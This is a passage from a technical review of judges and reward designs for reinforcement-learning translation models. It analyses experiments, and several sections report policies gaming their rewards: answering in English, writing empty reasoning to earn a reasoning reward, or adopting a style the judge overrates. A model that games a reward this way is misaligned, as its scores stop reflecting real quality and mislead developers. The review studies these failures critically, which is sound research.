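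These results also don't show whether the second signal fixes the decline that prompted it. That decline appeared in GPT-4o's ratings of subtitles, and the paper gives no subtitle results with the BLEU prediction. It has no run with the BLEU prediction alone either, so we can't tell how much the ranking part contributed to the WMT gains.

The other ablation compares two losses for training the BLEU prediction. Training with mean absolute error gave an average error of 0.19, while mean squared error gave 0.93 and lowered the judge's ranking accuracy from 99.5 to 97.0 per cent. Li and colleagues explain that squaring makes errors below 1 too small to learn from. But BLEU here runs from 0 to 1, so always guessing 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. An average error of 0.93 therefore suggests that the squared-error version failed to train at all, so the result is only weak evidence against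 squared error in general.

### Outside the training data

The results in *RIVAL* suggest that its method harms performance outside the training data less than fine-tuning does, but they don't support the paper's claim to improve translation without such harm. Li and colleagues trained the WMT policy only on Chinese and English, then tested it on German. From English to German, COMETKiwi fell from 71.53 to 68.74 after three rounds with both signals, compared with 67.88 after fine-tuning. From German to English, it fell from 74.18 to 72.23, compared with 71.19. The scores dropped further in each round, with or without the BLEU prediction, so the drift that helped on Chinese gradually made the policy worse at German.

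The subtitle policy's ratings on Chinese-to-German medical translation hardly changed. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.94 before training and 2.96, 2.99 and 2.93 after the three rounds.

### Better translators and better translations

The labels record which model produced a translation, which is only a rough guide to its quality. GPT-4o presumably mistranslates some subtitles that Qwen gets right, and the judge learns to prefer those mistakes. This matters more as the policy improves. If the policy matched GPT-4o on a third of the sentences, the judge would still treat its translations of those sentences as inferior, and could distinguish them from GPT-4o's only by style. The similarity filter removes some of these cases, but not those where a good translation uses different words from GPT-4o's.

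GRPO also uses the judge for a task it wasn't trained on. The judge learned to tell two translators apart, but in GRPO it has to rank 16 candidates from the same translator. It could be almost perfect at the first task and still be poor at the second. The filters for repetition and wrong-language text add to the risk, because they removed such outputs from the first judge's training data, so it was not trained to score them low.

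*RIVAL* comes closest to addressing this problem with its BLEU prediction, which grades a weak translation instead of only marking it as worse. But that prediction's target is similarity to the strong translation, which always scores 1, so a better translation in different words would still score lower. Li and colleagues also note that WMT scores were still rising in the third round, and suggest that further rounds could take the policy past the strong translator. The policy already scored slightly above GPT-4o on BLEU in both directions, but on COMETKiwi it only matched GPT-4o into English and trailed it by 3 points into Chinese.

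A more practical objection is the amount of compute required. Each round retrains a 72-billion-parameter judge, for which Li and colleagues used 64 of Huawei's Ascend processors, while the policy needed eight Nvidia H800s. Sharing one model between the ranking and BLEU outputs avoids training a second judge, but the shared model still needs repeated updates. *The Flip Side of RLHF* describes a lighter approach that feeds the policy's internal representations into the judge so that the judge can adapt as the policy changes.

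Research outside translation suggests that updating the judge helps, within limits. In simulations where a stronger reward model stood in for human preferences, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and that improvements levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was the most robust choice, though it reduced flexibility. *RIVAL*'s algorithm appears to continue from the previous round's policy, so restarting might have prevented the decline on subtitles. Frequent updates also don't guarantee stability. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier algorithms for training on fresh feedback collapsed after some number of batches, and that a small change to the policy's update rule prevented the collapse.

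*Index-Translate* (2026), a later family of translation models, uses RIVAL only to supplement other rewards. For general translation, these include XCOMET with a reference, a check on the target language, and a language model's judgement of whether the translation is faithful to the source.

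## Generative judges that score translations singly, in pairs or as a group

*RIVAL* tried to repair a judge by retraining it on newer translations. Another approach is to let the judge compare candidates with each other. Yang and colleagues argue that a generative judge cannot tell close candidates apart when it scores them one at a time, so they built a groupwise judge, GRRM (Group Relative Reward Model).

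### Ties and noise in single scores

Suppose a judge scores four translations separately and gives each a 4. GRPO then gets no training signal from that sentence. If noise in the judge's scoring raises one score to a 5, the mean becomes 4.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so that translation's advantage is about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58. An advantage of 1.73 is the highest possible in a group of four, and it goes to a translation that is no better than the rest.

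If the judge gives an undeserved 5 one time in ten, independently for each candidate, about 29 per cent of such groups contain exactly one 5, and 66 per cent still tie. Even if these errors cancel over many sentences, they make real differences harder to learn. Leaving the standard deviation out of the formula reduces the errors' influence. The stray 5 then has an advantage of +0.75, while a translation that scores 10 against three 4s has +4.5. Yang and colleagues left the standard deviation out when training their judge and apparently also when training their translation models.

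They also measured how often strong language models give a translation the maximum score. Across seven test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 28 to 64 per cent of translations when it scored them singly and 22 to 40 per cent when it scored them in groups. DeepSeek-R1 did so for 19 to 47 per cent singly and 3 to 13 per cent in groups.

One example is a Chinese restaurant notice that literally offers a "seven-five discount", meaning that customers pay 75 per cent of the price. When DeepSeek-R1 scored the translations singly, it gave 10 to both "75% off" and "25% off", although only the second is correct. When it compared the two, it gave them 1 and 10 respectively. Because the two translations contradict each other, the number is an obvious thing to check.

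In a less convincing example, three versions of a headline about women in Afghanistan refer to their political "status", "role" and "clout". Gemini gave each a 10 when scoring them singly, but 10, 9 and 8 when scoring them together. The differences between the joint scores give GRPO a training signal, but they may reflect little more than Gemini's preference for certain words.

### How the groupwise judge learns to rank

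Yang and colleagues built GRRM from Qwen2.5-7B, using about 18,800 Chinese–English examples. For each source they sampled two to four translations, sometimes adding a human translation, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rank and score the group. The judge therefore learned Gemini's preferences rather than those of human raters.

GRRM first learned to imitate Gemini's analyses. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for putting each pair of candidates in the right order:

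$$R_{\mathrm{acc}}=\frac{1}{\binom{G}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{sgn}(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)=\mathrm{sgn}(q_i-q_j)\big]$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is GRRM's score for candidate $i$, $q_i$ is Gemini's, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ gives the sign (positive, negative or zero). A tie therefore counts as correct only if Gemini also gave a tie. A second reward compares the gaps between scores. The reward for a pair is 1 if GRRM's gap equals Gemini's, 0.6 if it is off by one point, 0.2 if it is off by two, and 0 if it is off by more. If GRRM's written ranking contradicts its scores, the whole reward is zero.

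Suppose Gemini gives three translations 8, 6 and 6, and GRRM gives them 9, 7 and 6. GRRM orders two of the three pairs as Gemini does, which earns 0.67. Its score gaps within the pairs differ from Gemini's by zero, one and one, which earns an average of 0.73. The total is 1.40.

### Ranking accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared GRRM with three other judges. They trained two of these, a single-candidate generative judge and a scalar Bradley–Terry judge, from the same Qwen model. The third was CometKiwi-XXL, a large scalar QE judge, which they used unchanged. They call scalar judges discriminative.

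Five of the test sets use human ratings from WMT. The sixth is a challenge set of idioms, slang and specialist terms, on which the judge must rank an expert's translation above a machine translation. The first column below averages the five human-rated sets.

| Judge | Human-rated sets (%) | Challenge set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, singly | 57.2 | 51.3 |
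| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a group | 66.4 | 88.9 |
| Trained generative judge, singly | 50.6 | 38.4 |
| Bradley–Terry judge | 62.8 | 58.8 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 62.8 | 46.7 |
| GRRM | 62.5 | 73.9 |

Both Gemini and the trained Qwen judges ranked the candidate translations much better when given them together. But GRRM's lead over the scalar judges comes entirely from the challenge set, since both scalar judges did slightly better on the human-rated sets.

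The test also penalizes judges that give whole-number scores, because a tie counts as an error whenever the human scores differ. For GRPO, a tie does less harm than a reversed order. The single-candidate judge's 38.4 per cent probably reflects many ties, so it doesn't mean the judge usually preferred the machine translation. The human-rated groups were easier than those in training, because each had to include the best- and worst-rated translations available for its source.

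Access to other candidate translations helped judges on the challenge set, even without written reasoning. MT-Ranker, a pairwise judge, and COMET-poly, a scalar judge that takes a second translation as context, each reached about 66 per cent on that set. But their averages over all six sets were 56.0 and 53.6 per cent, below CometKiwi-XXL's 60.2.

The two generative Qwen judges differ in their training labels as well as in how they read the candidates. The single-candidate judge learned from scores that Gemini gave to translations one at a time, which included many ties, while GRRM learned from Gemini's group scores. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative metric by reinforcement learning on 60,000 pairwise preferences from two language pairs. The metric analyses a translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness before giving a quality score, and it was competitive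 with leading scalar metrics and GPT-4-based judges on the WMT tests from 2022 to 2024. Better training labels might therefore have improved the single-candidate judge too.

### Training translation models with GRRM

The policy was also a Qwen2.5-7B model. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on Chinese–English examples in which Gemini reasoned before translating, then trained it with a variant of GRPO on about 150,000 examples in ten languages, with four candidates per source. The seven target languages in the first row are German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese and Russian.

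| Test | BLEURT, before → after | DeepSeek-R1's score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English→seven languages | 57.1 → 64.7 | 67.9 → 83.9 |
| English→Chinese | 60.0 → 64.8 | 77.0 → 87.8 |
| Chinese→English | 67.1 → 67.4 | 87.8 → 92.2 |
| Challenge set, English→Chinese | 62.4 → 67.1 | 72.4 → 82.6 |
| Challenge set, Chinese→English | 67.7 → 69.6 | 80.9 → 85.9 |

Part of the large gain in the first row repairs damage from the fine-tuning stage, which used only Chinese and English. The fine-tuned model scored 67.9 on the seven languages, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 72.5. But after direct training with GRRM, the instruction-tuned version's score from another evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 70.8 to 82.4. Most of the gain therefore probably goes beyond repairing that damage.

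The study didn't use human raters to evaluate the trained policies. The policies also improved when scored by MetricX-24 and, on the challenge set, by two newer language models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. These results are more reassuring because none of these evaluators is Gemini, whose labels trained the judge, but the gains could still reflect preferences that many language models share.

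Some of the gain was available without reinforcement learning. Using GRRM to pick the best of four outputs from the fine-tuned model raised the average score from gpt-oss-120b over the four Chinese–English tests from 77.4 to 82.5. After reinforcement learning, single outputs averaged 87.6.

### Which judges the policies exploited

Yang and colleagues repeated the training with other judges as the reward. These are the scores from gpt-oss-120b:

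| Reward | Chinese→English | English→Chinese | English→seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Bradley–Terry judge | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Generative judge, singly | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

(The paper prints 83.86 as GRRM's score on the seven languages from both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

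These results don't support their broad conclusion that scalar judges are prone to reward hacking. BLEURT and CometKiwi, both scalar judges, raised quality in every column. BLEURT came within 2 points of GRRM on the seven languages, although it had human translations to compare against and GRRM did not. The single-candidate generative judge produced by far the worst result. The policy trained with it often answered in English, whatever language the user requested. The reward approached its maximum early in training while quality collapsed, so this run meets all three conditions for reward hacking.

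The evidence against the Bradley–Terry judge is weaker. The paper reports that training with this judge also led to answers in English, and the score on the English→Chinese challenge set fell from 74.3 to 66.9. But scores on the ordinary tests barely changed, so the paper overstates the results when it calls them catastrophic. It also doesn't give the share of answers in English or a reward curve for this run.

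The same judge worked well with a policy that translated without written reasoning. It raised that policy's score from 79.4 to 85.4 on English→Chinese and from 75.3 to 78.2 on the seven languages, about the same as GRRM. The single-candidate generative judge still failed, with the policy scoring 7.1 on the seven languages.

However, reasoning may not explain the difference. The policy without reasoning had already been fine-tuned on all ten languages, while the reasoning policy had been fine-tuned only on Chinese and English. A policy that already reliably writes in the requested language produces fewer English answers for a judge to overrate. The two runs also used different weights for an extra loss that reinforces candidates with positive advantages.

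The ranking tests barely revealed this problem, since the Bradley–Terry judge was within 3 points of GRRM on English→German and English→Russian. The WMT translations in those tests probably included few answers in the wrong language.

### When every candidate is bad

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GRRM may give a high score to the best candidate in a group of poor translations. This is partly a limitation of GRPO, which reinforces the least bad candidate with any kind of judge.

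A relative judge can make the problem worse by spreading bad candidates across the whole scale. Suppose a single-candidate judge scores four bad translations 1, 1, 2 and 2, while a groupwise judge scores them 3, 5, 8 and 10. If the advantage is just the score minus the group mean, the best candidate's advantage is +0.5 with the first judge and +3.5 with the second. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes most of this difference.

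This does more harm when the fault is more common, so a groupwise judge is better suited to preventing a collapse than to reversing one. If a tenth of outputs are in the wrong language, independently of one another, about a third of groups of four contain both faulty and sound candidates, and only one group in 10,000 is entirely faulty. In the mixed groups, GRRM can rank the sound candidates higher and make the fault rarer. If nine tenths of outputs are in the wrong language, about two thirds of groups are entirely faulty, and GRRM rewards the best of the wrong-language answers in those groups.

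Yang and colleagues suggest combining the ranking with absolute quality requirements, but leave this to future work. WALAR's language check is one such requirement, since a group whose outputs are all in the wrong language produces no update.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a judge of literary translation

Wang, Meng and Zhou (2026), in *DeepTrans*, scored candidates singly but used a much larger judge, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate English literary sentences into Chinese, most of them containing metaphors or similes. The policy wrote its reasoning before each translation, and training sampled eight candidates per source. The reward was

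$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the format is wrong}\\ r_{\mathrm{trans}}+20\,r_{\mathrm{thought}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $r_{\mathrm{trans}}$ is the judge's score for the translation, from 0 to 100, and $r_{\mathrm{thought}}$ is 0, 1 or 2 depending on how detailed the judge finds the reasoning.

Halfway through training, the policy was writing in the style of classical Chinese literature, with words that are uncommon in modern Chinese. Wang, Meng and Zhou attribute this style to a bias in the judge. The style could explain why COMETKiwi scores fell while the reward rose. But COMETKiwi agrees poorly with human judgments of literary text, so the fall is weak evidence that the translations were worse. GPT-4o still scored the stylised translations above the starting model's, although one of its prompts was the same as the judge's. The human evaluation covered only the finished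 policy, so it is unknown whether readers would have disliked the stylised translations.

The policy later dropped the style and its COMETKiwi score recovered. The same happened when the judge used a 5-point scale, but with a 3-point scale the style grew stronger. Wang, Meng and Zhou explain this as another problem of ties: small improvements don't change a coarse score, so the policy gets no extra reward for moving away from the style. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison appears to rest on one run per scale.

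The reasoning was also easy to game. Without $r_{\mathrm{thought}}$, the policy soon stopped reasoning. When reasoning shorter than ten tokens earned no reward, the policy wrote empty remarks about first understanding the sentence and then expressing it in fluent Chinese. Even with the full reward, the reasoning shrank from over 800 tokens to about 100 before growing to 200.

Five bilingual evaluators picked the best and worst of four systems' translations. A system's score is the share of times they picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the policy, whatever the judge's biases. On the main test set, the policy's score rose from −0.29 to +0.22 for accuracy of meaning and from −0.27 to +0.27 for literary quality. Results on two books were similar.

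Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later scored the same policy with other language models in *Better Literary Translation*. Kimi K2 is a much larger general-purpose model, and the two LitMT models are the team's own.

| System | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 71.7 | 87.2 |
| LitMT-14B | 69.1 | 88.5 |
| LitMT-8B | 67.3 | 88.1 |
| DeepTrans-7B | 61.2 | 88.1 |

Claude scores DeepTrans more than 10 points below Kimi K2, while DeepSeek V3.1, a later version of the judge used in training, scores it slightly higher than Kimi K2. The policy could have learned to produce translations that DeepSeek models score highly, but DeepSeek also scores both LitMT models above Kimi K2, and Lin and colleagues did not use DeepSeek to train them. Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek gives good translations similar scores, which would also make it a poor source of rewards for GRPO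 late in training.

A judge of this size is also expensive. Wang, Meng and Zhou used eight GPUs to run it and eight more to train the policy. Lin and colleagues estimate that the judge's scoring for one training run would cost $318 at commercial prices, and developers would have to pay again for every new model.

### Pairwise judges and human raters

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, used a pairwise judge as a reward across 47 language varieties. The task was to answer users' prompts as a native speaker would, rather than to translate. The judge reads two responses together and grades each from 1 to 5.

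Before any training, every language model tested graded responses better in pairs than singly. GPT-4.1's grades matched people's verdicts (first better, second better or tie) in 42 per cent of cases when it graded singly and 59 per cent when it graded in pairs. Giving it three graded examples raised the single-response figure only to 44 per cent.

A copy of Qwen3-4B trained to judge pairs provided the rewards for training another copy as the policy. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses. The judge graded them in pairs, and each response's reward was its average grade. Unlike a count of wins, this average keeps some information about how far apart the judge rated the responses.

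Another judge, built from Llama 4 Scout, checked the result alongside native speakers in ten languages:

| Evaluator | Average grade, before → after | Trained policy better | Original better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout judge | 3.36 → 4.22 | 69.7% | 9.6% | 20.7% |
| Human raters | 3.31 → 3.67 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 9.1% |

People agreed that the policy had improved, but their average grade rose by only 0.36, compared with 0.86 for the Llama judge. They also preferred the original response more than three times as often as the judge did. Whitehouse and colleagues had trained the Llama judge on the same kind of annotations as the judge that supplied the reward, so the two may share errors.

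The researchers suspect that automatic judges favour an exaggerated version of native style, but they don't test this. They left factual accuracy out of the experiment because their judges were poor at assessing it. The ten languages were also relatively well resourced, so the gap could be different in the other 37 varieties.

### Turning rankings into rewards

A pairwise judge's verdict must be converted into a number before it can serve as a reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, tested ways of doing this on chat and reasoning tasks. They trained a scalar and a generative judge on the same human preferences. The generative judge was much better at picking the preferred response, but most of this advantage disappeared when it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

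The reward is usually the probability that the judge assigns to the word naming the candidate as the winner over a reference response. After the judge writes out its reasons, that probability is often close to 0 or 1. Four candidates might then receive 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 and 0.998. The last one would have an advantage of −1.73, even though the difference means almost nothing.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues replaced the probability with a count of wins, either against the other candidates or against a fixed set of responses from a reference model, called anchors. The table gives the results with 8-billion-parameter judges. AlpacaEval 2 uses an automatic evaluator, and MATH-500 consists of mathematics problems with known answers.

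| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar judge | 33.2 | 42.0 |
| Generative judge, probability | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| Generative judge, wins within the group | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Generative judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 47.8 |

The gains on mathematics matter because they don't depend on another language model's opinion. Whether they would carry over to translation is untested.

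If the judge's verdicts are consistent, win counts within a group reflect the order of the candidates but not the size of the quality gaps, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that they reflect both. Four candidates have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins whether the best is far ahead or barely ahead, so a trivial difference in wording can have as much effect as a mistranslation.

Anchors could avoid this, because two similar candidates may beat the same anchors and tie. They could also help when every candidate is bad. If all the candidates lose to every anchor, they all score zero and the policy isn't updated. But anchors don't necessarily reduce the computation needed for training. Comparing eight candidates with eight anchors takes 64 calls to the judge, more than twice as many as comparing the candidates with each other.

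## Rewards built from several metrics

An output that one metric overrates may score badly on another, so many developers reward the policy with a sum of several scores. *Mending the Holes*, for example, added a word-alignment term to MetricX. Whether a sum helps depends on how much the metrics' weaknesses overlap and how much each metric affects the total.

### Adding BLEU to a learned metric

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under five rewards: BLEU, COMET, CometKiwi, BLEU plus COMET, and BLEU plus CometKiwi. Each score ran from 0 to 1. The policy wrote reasoning before each translation. It was trained with GRPO on 20,000 sentence pairs, from German to English and in both directions between English and Chinese. The texts included laws, medical documents, subtitles and web novels.

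When Ye and colleagues used a learned metric as the only reward, its score rose while BLEU fell rapidly. They call this reward hacking and say the policy wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. They therefore used BLEU plus COMET as the reward for their final models. Both metrics rose during training, as did CometKiwi, which was not part of the reward.

An accurate paraphrase can lower BLEU, so the drop doesn't prove that the translations got worse. BLEU also fell for the models trained by Shu and colleagues, yet crowd workers slightly preferred those models' coverage. Copying source words would be a definite fault and easy to count, but the paper gives no copying rate, example translations or human ratings for the runs with a single learned metric. The caption to the curves even states that translation quality improved under all settings.

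Nor does a learned metric always pull BLEU down, as the small model that Feng and colleagues trained on COMETKiwi alone showed.

The evidence that adding BLEU fixed the problem is also indirect. Ye and colleagues cite curves from their final models, which had first learned from about 7,000 worked examples of reasoning and also trained with a penalty for repetitive reasoning, so the reward was not the only difference. A KL penalty seems to have mattered little for translation quality. With the combined reward, the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi stayed between 64.4 and 64.9 as the penalty's weight $\beta$ varied from 0 to 0.05.

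The human evaluation covered only the finished 14-billion-parameter model, which three professional translators compared with other systems on 100 sentences. The model beat TowerInstruct-13B, an earlier translation model, by 54 per cent to 30, and lost to the far larger DeepSeek-V3 by 27.5 to 40.5. These results don't show whether adding BLEU helped, because the comparison included no policy trained on a single metric. A language model also sorted the systems' errors into types, but the percentages for each system add up to 100, so they don't show which system made fewer errors.

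The gains from training were uneven. The closest comparison for which the paper gives separate scores is a model fine-tuned on worked reasoning without reinforcement learning:

| Model | BLEU | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 23.74 | 80.74 | 80.46 |
| Fine-tuning, then BLEU plus COMET as reward | 30.58 | 82.52 | 81.21 |

The worked examples differed a little between the two models, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, BLEU gained almost four times as many points as COMET, even though both had the same weight in the reward. We would expect this if BLEU varied more than COMET among the candidate translations of a sentence.

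### How the reward with the larger spread takes over

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each reward in a sum affects GRPO's advantage. With many candidates per source, the correlation between reward $R_k$ and the advantage $A$ is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_k,A)=\frac{\sigma_k^2+\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}(R_k,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of $R_k$ and $\sigma$ that of the sum. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_k/\sigma$. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 then have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

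For English-to-Chinese translation, Ichihara and colleagues added BLEURT to a readability score from TRank, a model built to measure how hard Wikipedia text is to read in many languages. TRank gives harder text a higher score, so they reversed its sign to reward easy text. TRank does not compare the translation with the source. Among Llama's translations of literary texts, social media posts and speech, TRank scores varied 11 to 24 times as widely as BLEURT scores. These figures are only a rough guide because they measure the spread across different sentences, while GRPO depends on the spread among candidate translations of the same sentence.

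The invented scores below show the effect in a group of four. "Readability" is TRank with its sign reversed.

| Candidate | BLEURT | Readability | Advantage from the plain sum | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, most accurate | 0.74 | 2.5 | −0.51 | +0.39 |
| Chinese, hardest to read | 0.72 | 2.0 | −1.10 | −0.51 |
| Chinese, easiest to read | 0.70 | 3.0 | +0.01 | +0.19 |
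| English | 0.60 | 4.5 | +1.59 | −0.07 |

Readability alone would give advantages of −0.53, −1.07, 0 and +1.60, almost exactly the same as the plain sum. BLEURT ranks the English answer last by 0.10, a wide margin for BLEURT, but this has little effect on the sum because the readability scores differ by whole points.

MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{MO}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

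Here $r_{k,i}$ is the score that reward $k$ gives candidate $i$. Multiplying one reward by ten no longer changes the advantages. If two rewards have correlation $\rho$, each has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 if they are uncorrelated. In the example, the most accurate translation now has the highest advantage. The English answer's advantage is slightly negative because its very good readability score nearly cancels its very poor BLEURT score.

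### Results for Qwen and Llama

Ichihara and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on older WMT data and tested them on WMT 2024. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the starting model's on accuracy and readability. The table gives the results for English to Chinese. A lower TRank score means easier text.

| Model | Training | BLEURT | TRank | Trained model preferred (%) |
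|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 0.73 | −2.73 | – |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.71 | −3.20 | 53.9 |
| Qwen | GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.73 | −2.98 | 62.4 |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.73 | −2.85 | 68.1 |
| Llama | None | 0.69 | −2.44 | – |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.62 | −2.98 | 33.2 |
| Llama | GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.60 | −3.15 | 28.3 |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.71 | −2.55 | 71.7 |

For Llama, plain GRPO clearly led to reward hacking. Readability improved, but BLEURT scores and GPT-4o-mini's verdicts got worse, and 68.7 per cent of the outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7 per cent before training. With MO-GRPO, the figure was 5.6 per cent. The Qwen results don't show the same failure. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts still slightly favoured the GRPO-trained model over the original, and the paper gives no language rates for Qwen.

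Leaving out the standard deviation did not help Llama, because it does not change the order of the candidates. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also changes only the denominator and keeps the summed reward, so the English answer in the example would still rank first.

A direct penalty solved the language problem about as well. Ichihara and colleagues gave any output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese a TRank score of 10, far worse than normal text receives, and trained Llama again:

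| Training | Not in Chinese, no penalty (%) | Not in Chinese, with penalty (%) | Preferred to starting model, with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7 | 1.2 | 71.5 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 70.7 | 1.2 | 69.6 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6 | 0.6 | 74.0 |

Plain GRPO with the penalty scored 71.5 per cent, almost the same as MO-GRPO without it (71.7 per cent). Using both was slightly better, although the difference between 1.2 and 0.6 per cent is only about five sentences. A rule is therefore enough when developers already know the fault. Separate normalisation does not require anyone to predict the fault, but one of the rewards must penalise it.

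However, the detector identified only 851 of the human translations as Chinese, in a test set of apparently 997 sentences, so the penalty would also apply to some good translations.

Ichihara and colleagues found the same kind of failure in English-to-Japanese translation, where they used jReadability, a readability score for Japanese. One source sentence says that technology has changed our lives and that many people now work from home. The Llama model trained with GRPO produced a simpler English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The one trained with MO-GRPO produced a Japanese translation, which scored 0.40 and 0.69. The plain sum is therefore higher for the English, at 1.56 against 1.09. This is partly because BLEURT scored the English only 0.12 below the Japanese, which garbled "working from home".

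Sampling more candidates made the problem worse for GRPO. With Sarashina, a Japanese model, increasing the group from two candidates to six raised GRPO's readability score from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered its BLEURT score from 0.67 to 0.64, while MO-GRPO's stayed at 0.68 or 0.69. As in RAFT, a larger group probably gave rare faults more chances to appear and be rewarded.

The size of MO-GRPO's improvement is uncertain, because the study has no human ratings and GPT-4o-mini's judgements are sometimes hard to explain. For Qwen in Japanese, MO-GRPO left BLEURT at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model 88.8 per cent of the time. Either small gains on individual sentences decided most comparisons, or GPT-4o-mini was responding to something neither reward measured.

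### What separate normalisation leaves unsolved

Separate normalisation can also amplify noise, because it gives trivial differences in BLEURT as much influence as large differences in readability. A fixed scale avoids this. Ichihara and colleagues tried one with means and standard deviations estimated once on WMT 2021 data. Like MO-GRPO, it prevented reward hacking, and it performed only slightly worse. This suggests that the rewards need comparable scales but not necessarily a new scale for every group. But one scale may not suit every kind of text. Llama's average jReadability score, for instance, was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media.

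MO-GRPO also gives every reward equal weight, which makes little sense if one reward is much less reliable than another. Ichihara and colleagues suggest adding weights but do not test them.

*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward in the same way, then normalises the sum across the whole training batch. It argues that a plain sum loses information, since a candidate scoring 1 and 0 on two rewards receives the same advantage as one scoring 0 and 1. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared normalising before adding with adding before normalising on mathematics problems, keeping everything else unchanged. Normalising first gave a peak accuracy of 73.0 per cent on one benchmark, compared with 69.4 per cent for adding first. The experiment used two internal reward signals and no translation judges, so it supports the general method more than its use in translation.

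*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards still reinforce each other after separate normalisation. Suppose two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is uncorrelated with both. With equal weights, the two similar rewards each have a correlation of 0.84 with the total, while the third has a correlation of only 0.47. Two learned metrics that miss the same fault can therefore outweigh the one reward that detects it.

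### Five rewards in TranslateGemma

Google's TranslateGemma models use a larger mixture. The Google Translate Research Team (2026), in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, started from three sizes of Gemma 3, a general-purpose model. The team fine-tuned them on translations, then applied reinforcement learning with five rewards:

- MetricX-24-QE scores the whole translation against the source.
- AutoMQM, a Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on human MQM ratings from 2020 to 2023, marks individual errors and their severity.
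- chrF compares the translation with a reference, which none of the other rewards uses.
- A naturalness rater, which is a prompted copy of the policy's base model, marks passages that a native speaker would not have written.
- A general reward model covers other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions.

These rewards are less independent than they appear. MetricX and AutoMQM both imitate MQM scoring. For the chrF references, the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 128 translations of each source and kept those that MetricX-24-QE rated best. A policy that moves closer to these references therefore also moves towards text that MetricX rates well.

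AutoMQM and the naturalness rater give scores to particular words, so training need not reinforce a mistake along with the rest of a good translation. For token $t$ of candidate $i$, the advantage before the final normalisation is

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\mathrm{seq}}+A_{i,t}^{\mathrm{span}}$$

The first term comes from rewards for the whole translation and is the same for every token. The second comes from the marked passages. Suppose a translation has a whole-sequence advantage of +1, but AutoMQM marks one word as a major error, which contributes −5. That word then has an advantage of −4 and the rest keep +1, so training discourages the mistake and reinforces the other words.

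The team normalises the advantages across the batch only after adding them, so the scale of each reward still matters. They doubled the chrF reward to bring its scale close to that of the others. The report doesn't show how much influence each reward had after that.

### Where people and MetricX disagreed

The team automatically evaluated the models on 55 language pairs, all with English as the source. MetricX scores improved on every pair at every model size. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average MetricX error score fell from 4.04 to 3.09, and the score on COMET-22, which was not used as a reward, rose from 83.1 to 84.4. According to Google's *TranslateGemma* announcement, the training data covered nearly 500 more pairs, for which the company had no confirmed results.

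Professional translators used MQM to rate translations in ten language pairs. To make the comparison between systems fairer, the same person rated every system's translation of a given document. The table shows their scores and the MetricX scores for the 27-billion-parameter models, and lower is better for both. MetricX scored translations of WMT 2024 texts, while the translators rated translations of WMT 2025 texts, so the useful comparison is the direction and relative size of each change.

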